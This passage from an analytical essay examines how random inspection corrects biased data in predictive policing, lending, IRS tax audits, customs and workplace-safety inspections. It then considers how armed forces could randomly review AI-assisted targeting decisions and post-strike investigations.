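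The third step keeps new information coming from every district without random draws. Elzayn and colleagues prove that if daily crime follows a Poisson distribution, the estimates approach the true averages and the allocation approaches the best fair one. They tested the algorithm using reported crimes from 21 Philadelphia police districts, about 564 a day in total. With 500 officers, the allocation settled well before the end of 2,000 simulated days. The algorithm still underestimated crime in every district, but by a similar proportion, so this hardly affected the allocation.

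The Poisson assumption supplies much of the missing information. Suppose one officer is in a district every day and finds a crime on 63 per cent of days. If daily crimes follow a Poisson distribution, the average must be one crime a day. But if the district has ten crimes on 63 per cent of days and none on the rest, the officer records the same data and the average is 6.3 crimes a day.

Without such an assumption, Elzayn and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a fair result only if, for many rounds, it sends each district half as many officers as the district has residents, which no police force could do. However, the theorem covers only extremely strict fairness limits. If the largest district has 50,000 residents, the theorem applies when the limit allows chances of discovery to differ between districts by less than one in 100,000. A more tolerant standard might require much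 less exploration.

### Randomised decision rules

In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues show how a strict cut-off can prevent learning. They simulated a bank that was profitable if at least 70 per cent of its loans were repaid. The bank initially accepted only applicants above a certain credit score, then trained a model on 10,000 records and used it for later decisions. If the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, and they report that more data would not have helped.

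They also prove that repeated retraining may not solve the problem. If the first rule is too strict and the learning method changes its decisions only when it finds errors in its own records, the bank will never accept the people it wrongly rejected. Those people generate no records, so the method finds no errors.

Their solution is an exploring policy, which gives every type of applicant some chance of acceptance. One version accepts everyone whom the model favours and accepts the rest with a probability that falls with their score, a:

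probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), for a below 0

An applicant with a score of −1 has a 27 per cent chance of acceptance, while one with a score of −5 has a 0.7 per cent chance. After each round, the algorithm weights every outcome by one divided by that applicant's probability of acceptance. It uses the weighted outcomes to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect profit, then adjusts the policy in the direction that raises profit.

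The researchers tested this on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, treating the recorded rearrests as the truth. The strict rule did slightly better at first. After 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies had a higher total benefit, even counting the losses from their early mistakes, and they treated white and non-white defendants more equally. This is encouraging evidence that the gains from exploration can outweigh the losses, but the researchers note that the records probably already had selective labels. They also warn that small acceptance probabilities make the estimates highly variable, for the same reason that district B had the larger standard error.

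Random exploration can be limited to people who score above a set minimum. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, set this minimum below the normal cut-off. A bank using their method accepts everyone above the cut-off, accepts applicants between the minimum and the cut-off at random with a chosen probability, and rejects everyone below the minimum. It then updates its estimates and moves both the minimum and the cut-off. The researchers prove that the estimates approach the true values if the scores of good and bad applicants each follow a single-peaked distribution with one unknown feature, such as its average.

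People below the lower limit still have no chance of being inspected, so the bank learns about them only through the assumed shape of the distribution. It would miss a group of people rated high-risk who would repay. In one simulation, exploration without a lower limit corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer wrong decisions. Bounded exploration did better when errors counted for more the further the applicant was from the cut-off.

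Yang and colleagues also consider cheaper, less reliable checks, such as offering a small loan before a large one. The bank learns more slowly this way because some people who repay the small loan would default on the large one, but its total losses can be lower. The police equivalent might be to review a person's file instead of searching him. The review would cause less harm, but any errors in the file would affect its result.

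### Remedies that add no observations

Fairness penalties change a model's output without filling gaps in its data. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, add one to the ETAS model. They choose the parameters that maximise

fit to the recorded crimes − χ · Σ (p_m − p_m′)²

where p_m is the amount of patrol per person in racial group m, and the sum covers every pair of groups. A larger χ makes unequal patrol levels more costly. The model also uses each area's racial composition to estimate its background crime rate, which allows the penalty to shift patrols between groups.

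They trained the model on 2012 crimes in Indianapolis and tested it on 2013 crimes, with 50 hotspots a day. Without the penalty, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents 2 to 4 times as much. With the penalty, patrol levels were close to equal for robbery and car theft, but for assault and burglary they were 20 to 35 per cent higher for Black and Hispanic residents. The penalty also reduced accuracy considerably. The unpenalised model scored 30 to 250 per cent higher on an index of how much crime the hotspots captured for their size, though the penalised model still did at least six times as well as choosing hotspots at random.

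A penalty lets a city limit unequal policing without knowing the true crime rates. If the original disparity came from biased arrests, some of the accuracy lost was just accuracy in predicting biased records. But if residents of minority neighbourhoods are victims more often, as Mohler and colleagues point out, the penalty takes police away from people who need them. A department cannot learn from the penalty which of these situations it is in. The penalty may move some patrols to neglected places and so produce new records there, but squares outside the 50 hotspots still get no patrols based on the predictions.

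Removing discovered incidents from the training data is simpler and cuts the direct link between patrols and labels. In the urn model, it gives the correct patrol shares if residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. It suits burglary better than drug offences, because removing discovered drug offences would leave almost no data to learn from. It also leaves the model fully exposed to unequal reporting, as in the Bogotá simulation. A department that sends some patrols at random should keep their records even if it discards the rest, because they are useful for checking residents' reports.

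A model of under-reporting is meant to estimate the crimes missing from police records. Wu and Frias-Martinez describe a neural network with two parts. One predicts true crime from past records and people's movements, and the other predicts the reporting rate from census data such as poverty and unemployment. During training, the network multiplies the two predictions and compares the result with recorded crime. For forecasts, it uses only the estimate of true crime. In tests on four American cities, this method improved fairness compared with both an uncorrected model and one with a fairness penalty, but reduced accuracy.

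The method requires no extra patrols and addresses a real source of error. Its lower accuracy is weak evidence against it, because the tests compared its forecasts with recorded crime, which a correct estimate of true crime would not match. A larger problem is that training checks only the product of the estimated amount of crime and the estimated share reported. Ten recorded crimes could mean 20 crimes with half of them reported, or 40 with a quarter reported. The method relies on the assumption that the census variables affect reporting and not crime itself to separate these cases. If poverty affects both, the network may attribute a real difference in crime to reporting, or the reverse, and recorded crime alone would not reveal the mistake.

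## Random inspection in practice and what could carry over to targeting

Most of the evidence for weighting and exploration comes from simulations. Tax authorities, customs offices and workplace-safety regulators face the same problem, because they learn whether a tax return, shipment or factory breaks the rules only by inspecting it. Some have long chosen part of their inspections at random, so their records provide evidence of how such corrections work in practice.

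### Random tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, runs operational audits of returns that look wrong and research audits of a random sample, which it examines almost line by line. For the research audits, the IRS groups returns by features such as income and draws at random within each group. It therefore knows each return's chance of selection and can weight the results to represent all taxpayers.

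Research audits measure how much tax people fail to report, and they also supply training labels. Since 1969, the IRS has used them to fit a formula that scores returns on the chance that an audit would change the tax owed. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS does not fit this formula to the results of operational audits, which made up about 98 per cent of audits for tax year 2014, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). So when a high score leads to an audit, the result does not become a training label. Operational audits do influence how the IRS divides up its random sample, but the sample weights account for that.

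The evidence for the formula comes from live use, without a comparison group. In the year before the IRS introduced it, 46 per cent of audits led to no change in the tax owed. For returns filed in 1994, the figure was about 19 per cent, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Tax Administration* (2002). Other things changed over those 25 years, so the formula may not explain the whole drop.

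The IRS planned to audit more than 150,000 random returns for tax year 1994, but postponed the study indefinitely in October 1995 after objections to its cost and the burden on taxpayers (GAO, *Tax Administration*, 1996). The formula therefore continued to rely on returns from 1988. For 1998 returns, 24 per cent of audits led to no change, and the IRS expected 27 per cent for returns filed in 2005. A rise from 19 to 24 per cent means that, in every 100,000 audits, 5,000 more people go through one that changes nothing. The likely cause is that taxpayers and tax law had changed. Feedback is an unlikely cause because the IRS had not retrained the formula on the returns it selected.

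The IRS restarted random audits with about 47,000 returns for tax year 2001. It planned to use more than 1,000 full-time staff at the peak and to keep the checks as light as possible. The original plan covered 49,000 returns. The IRS expected to verify 8,000 of them from databases without contacting the taxpayer and to settle another 9,000 by letter. It also planned line-by-line audits of 1,683 returns to measure what the lighter checks missed.

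The annual sample later settled at around 15,000 returns and then shrank. GAO's *Tax Gap* gives about 4,000 for each of tax years 2017 and 2018, 8,000 for 2019, 1,500 for 2020 and 4,000 for 2021. Shrinking the sample saved fairly little money. GAO estimated that an average audit opened in 2007 or 2008 cost $274 by mail and $2,278 in the field. At the field rate, 15,000 audits would cost about $34 million, or 2 per cent of the $1.6 billion that the IRS then spent on audits each year. The true cost was probably higher, because research audits are more thorough than most.

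### Combining revenue with measurement

Henderson and colleagues asked whether the same audits could both collect tax and measure underreporting. They simulated audit selection using research audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known. Each year, a selection method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The choices were random for the first two years. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 different subsets of the data.

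One method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into groups with similar predictions. It picks groups with higher predictions more often, then draws at random within the chosen group. This gives each return a known chance of selection, so the researchers could use inverse-probability weighting.

| Selection method | Tax found over nine years | Average error in estimated underreporting | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits with no change |
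|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random tenth, with a model's estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The differences in revenue between the first three methods are small enough to be due to chance. Always auditing the highest predictions did not cause a collapse, even though the model learned only from its own selections after the first two years. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the mix of returns provided some exploration by accident, and warn that this may not be enough in a larger population. The method could also audit about 6 per cent of the available returns, while the IRS audits roughly half a per cent of all returns.

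It is harder to choose between the methods by their estimates of underreporting than by their revenue. Adaptive bin sampling was almost exactly right on average, but a single run typically missed by about 31 per cent. The model's estimate in the second row typically missed by about 10 per cent, counting both its average error and its spread. An agency that needs one good figure this year might prefer the model's estimate. Over many years, however, random errors average out while a consistent error remains, and the researchers consider estimates unacceptable for many public uses if they have no guarantee against consistent error.

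The IRS already uses a related approach in live audits. For one sample of 1,500 returns, AI models group returns by how much each might reveal about new kinds of underreporting, and the IRS draws at random from each group. A second sample of 2,500 favours returns where an audit is likely to change the tax by a large amount. The IRS dropped its traditional sampling after tax year 2019, and GAO found in 2024 that the IRS still had no plan to evaluate the replacement.

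The smaller sample also gives less precise estimates for particular groups. It used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. The margin of error for this group is therefore at least twice as wide. To compensate, the IRS is exploring ways to add operational audits to its estimates. Those audits would bring selective labels back into the data unless the IRS corrected for how it chose which returns to audit.

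### Racial disparities and the choice of label

Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to investigate why the IRS audits Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. The disparity was largest among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit. Because the random audits revealed errors on returns that the IRS would not normally have checked, the researchers could simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit:

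| Rule for choosing among credit claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

All the rows except the first come from replaying old audits, and all the rates depend on estimates of taxpayers' race. The rule in the third row uses the true overclaims and still selects Black claimants almost twice as often, so much of the disparity comes from what the IRS chose to look for. Overclaimed credits often involve children whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, an error that was more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest underpayments usually came from unreported business income,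 and the taxpayers responsible were disproportionately not Black.

Looking for all unpaid tax would cost the IRS more per audit. Auditing a credit claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, and the first group's share of audits would rise from 3 to 93 per cent. The average cost would increase roughly tenfold, to about $345, but the average underpayment found would also rise, from $5,952 under the predicted-overclaims rule to $10,164.

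The type of model also affects who is audited. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), which also uses random audits, found that more flexible classification models shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Researchers can discover such effects with a random sample, but someone still has to decide which outcome the model should predict. In military use, even with a perfect random sample, someone would have to decide whether a civil defence worker employed by Hamas counts as an operative.

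### Customs inspections

Customs offices often inspect only 1 to 5 per cent of imports, and many choose a few of those inspections at random. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, tested whether the random checks are worth the lost revenue. They used 6.5 million import records from three African countries that had inspected nearly everything, so the records showed which goods were fraudulent.

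In the study's replay, customs gradually reduced inspections from 100 to 10 per cent of goods. A model chose what to inspect each week and was then retrained on the results. One version always picked the most suspicious goods, while the other made a tenth of its picks at random. The last two columns of the table show the extra duty found as a share of the most that could have been found by inspecting 10 per cent of goods.

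| Country | Fraudulent goods | Most suspicious only | With a random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In countries M and N, the gains from random inspections outweighed the losses, but by too little to mean much. In country T, the model without random inspections became little better than purely random inspection, finding 15.6 per cent of the possible duty compared with 11.1 per cent. Trade there had changed quickly, and one country that had supplied little of a certain product became its main source within a few years. The model kept selecting familiar goods, so its inspections provided little data on the new ones.

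This is the clearest example of exploration rescuing a model on real records, because both versions were tested on the same imports. But the records come from one country, and importers in a replay of past data cannot react to the inspections. The researchers also report that changing trade patterns harmed their model in a live pilot, but they give no figures for it.

More sophisticated exploration added little. Methods that looked for uncertain and varied goods raised the result in country T from 56.7 to at most 57.7 per cent. Choosing a tenth at random worked almost as well, and it also gives an agency a sample for estimating overall fraud. The right share probably varies. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, adjust it according to the model's recent performance and how much trade has changed.

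There is a theoretical reason for some caution about the better results in the other two countries. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a mathematical study of insurance claims, shows that always investigating the most suspicious claims can prevent a model from ever learning the true pattern of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted risk.

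### Workplace-safety inspections

The tax and customs studies mainly use random selection to find out who broke the rules, but random assignment can also show what an inspection achieves. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, with its state partners, can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

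One OSHA programme assigned some of its inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9 per cent. This result is stronger evidence than any of the replays because it comes from real inspections assigned at random. The effect could be measured because serious injuries are also recorded at workplaces that no inspector visits, whereas crimes that only a patrol would discover go unrecorded where no patrol is sent.

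The researchers then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with better targeting. If it had inspected the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries, it could have prevented up to twice as many as it did. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. The two rules can favor different workplaces, because a visit might prevent one injury at a factory with 50 expected injuries and four at a factory with 20. Based on the estimates, this difference seems to have mattered little here, but OSHA has not tested either rule in practice.

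OSHA randomised inspections only within a programme for dangerous workplaces, as Johnson and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper. The results therefore provide little evidence about the millions of workplaces that OSHA considered safe under the programme.

Evidence from lending is weaker. Kilbertus, Valdrighi, Yang and their colleagues simulated lenders' decisions, so their studies do not show what happens when a real bank accepts applicants it would normally reject.

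### Conditions for a useful random sample

To select cases by a known random rule, an agency needs a complete list of cases and a record of each one's chance of selection. GAO found that the IRS's finished documents did not contain enough detail for an analyst to run its new sampling models independently. Outsiders also need a reason to trust the draw. In *Improving the IRS National Research Program*, Steuerle discusses the selection for audit of two former senior FBI officials whom President Trump had often attacked. Steuerle thought it was most likely a coincidence, but outsiders cannot rule out a rigged draw unless they can check the procedure.

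Random inspection produces accurate labels only if the inspection reveals the truth, and even line-by-line audits miss a lot. For tax years 2014 to 2016, the research audits implied that individuals underreported about $145 billion of tax a year. The IRS adjusts statistically for errors that its examiners failed to detect, which raises the estimate to $278 billion, according to GAO. Nearly half the total therefore comes from the adjustment. If examiners miss more in some groups than in others, a model trained on the audits will underestimate underreporting in those groups, even though the sample was random.

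**Tolerable burden on the people inspected.** Research audits take up honest people's time and often require them to pay an adviser. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests, therefore proposes paying people whose audits lead to no change, unless they committed fraud (*Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits*, 2024).

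Random audits are vulnerable to cuts, partly because the people they burden know it and are more likely to complain than the people spared by better targeting, who don't know they were spared. Legal duties offer some protection. Federal guidance in 2018 required statistically valid estimates of improper payments with a margin of error of three percentage points, but later guidance gave agencies more discretion. Staff shortages are another threat. The number of IRS examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

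Random inspection works best when positive cases are common enough to find. In Henderson and colleagues' replay, 47 per cent of randomly chosen returns led to an adjustment of at least $200, and in the customs data, up to 8.2 per cent of goods were fraudulent. A few thousand random checks therefore produce many positive labels. But if 100 of the 55 million phones in the SKYNET data belonged to couriers, a random sample would need 550,000 phones to include one courier on average.

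### What an armed force could randomise

An armed force must not choose whom to attack at random. International humanitarian law permits attacks only on lawful targets, and a random draw provides no evidence that a person is one. A strike is also a poor way to learn a person's status, since it kills them. A force could instead randomise which people or objects receive an additional check, beyond the verification that the law requires before every attack.

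Lists of buildings meet the conditions best. The force has a complete list, new satellite images often show whether a site has changed, and the check intrudes on few people. Reviewers could estimate how many sites had changed use, as the school in Minab had, by comparing old and new images for a random sample of entries. They would probably not have found the school itself. A sample of 300 entries out of 10,000, for example, would have a 3 per cent chance of including it, and finding every error would require checking every entry.

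Nominations of people also form a complete list, although the truth is harder to establish. A review could work as follows:

1. The force gives every nomination a number and a known chance of review before anyone approves or rejects it.
2. An outside inspector draws the sample.
3. Reviewers from outside the targeting team examine the evidence without seeing the model's score or the first analyst's conclusion.
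4. They look for new evidence from a separate source, and the force postpones any strike that is not urgent until they finish.
5. They record "combatant", "not a combatant" or "cannot tell", and the force keeps all three answers.

The fourth step matters most, because reviewers who see only the original file may repeat its errors. The burden on those inspected is much less of an obstacle than in tax audits, because the review requires nothing of the nominated person and may save his life. The force could then follow the IRS and train later models only on the sampled cases. It would have far fewer labels, and many might be "cannot tell", but the model's own approvals would no longer count as confirmation.

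Post-strike investigations could use the same principle. Outside allegations now strongly influence which strikes a military examines. A force could instead select strikes at random on the day they happen, before anyone knows whether an allegation will follow. Site visits are expensive and dangerous, and American investigators rarely made them in Iraq and Syria. To limit these visits, investigators could adapt the IRS plan for 2001. They could review imagery for every sampled strike, interview witnesses by telephone for some, and visit a smaller random group to measure what the cheaper methods miss.

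Investigators would still be unable to reach some sites. They should keep these in the sample and return when they can, as Khan and Gopal did in areas that ISIS had recently lost. Interviews may also put witnesses at risk of reprisals from an armed group, so the force could not simply require people to take part.

### Random checks on people the system did not flag

Extra intelligence checks on unflagged people are the hardest correction to justify. Nearly everyone sampled would be a civilian, and the check could expose their private messages, movements and relationships. Someone under secret surveillance can't object or ask for compensation, whereas a taxpayer knows about an audit and can appeal.

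The checks could also create false suspicions, since repeatedly checking innocent people will sometimes turn up something that looks incriminating. Such a mistake may cost someone money in a tax audit, but in targeting it could lead to their death. The force would therefore need to keep the results separate from its target lists and delete the data on people it had cleared. Keeping them separate would be hard if a check uncovered what seemed to be a planned attack, but the force could at least require fresh evidence from another source before nominating anyone as a target.

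Because militants are rare, such a sample would find few whom the system had missed. It would mainly show how often ordinary people look suspicious. The SKYNET analysts assumed that 100,000 random phones belonged to innocent people, and careful checks on a few hundred of them would have tested that assumption. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off would find more missed cases, but it would also concentrate the intrusion on people who already look unusual. Sampling where the model is uncertain has a similar drawback. In the tax replay, a method of this kind audited more high-income people without finding more tax.

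A force could limit the harm by using only data it already holds. This would avoid new surveillance but leave out people it knows little about. Such a sample would find few missed cases, so it makes sense to start with buildings, nominations and past strikes.

### Secrecy, adversaries and known practice

Secrecy makes the draw easier to manipulate. A targeting unit could remove embarrassing strikes from the list or repeat the draw until it liked the result. To prevent this, the force could give a numbered list of strikes to an outside inspector with security clearance, who would then generate the random numbers. The inspector could publish the sample size, the number of cases investigators failed to resolve and the error rate, without naming any target.

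Kim and colleagues switch to random inspection when their model becomes unreliable, partly because importers may have worked out how to evade the model. An armed group could not avoid random reviews just by knowing about them. It could still coach witnesses, plant evidence or attack investigators, so the force should keep the dates and places of visits secret until they are over.

A random sample would probably be harder to protect in military targeting than in tax. American taxpayers can complain to Congress about badly targeted audits, while the civilians who would benefit from random reviews of military targeting usually live in another country and have no vote. The reviews would also produce evidence of a force's own mistakes. The US command for Africa stopped publishing its assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and a voluntary programme of random investigations could end as easily. A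 law that required a minimum sample and gave an outside body control of the programme's budget would make the programme harder to cut.

The nearest known military example is a check of randomly chosen Lavender targets, which the Israeli army reportedly made before approving wide use of the system. The check covered only people Lavender had flagged. The public accounts of SKYNET, Lavender and Maven do not describe a continuing programme of random reviews, random checks on unflagged people or randomly chosen post-strike investigations. Armed forces disclose so little about how they check their targeting that such programmes could exist without public knowledge.
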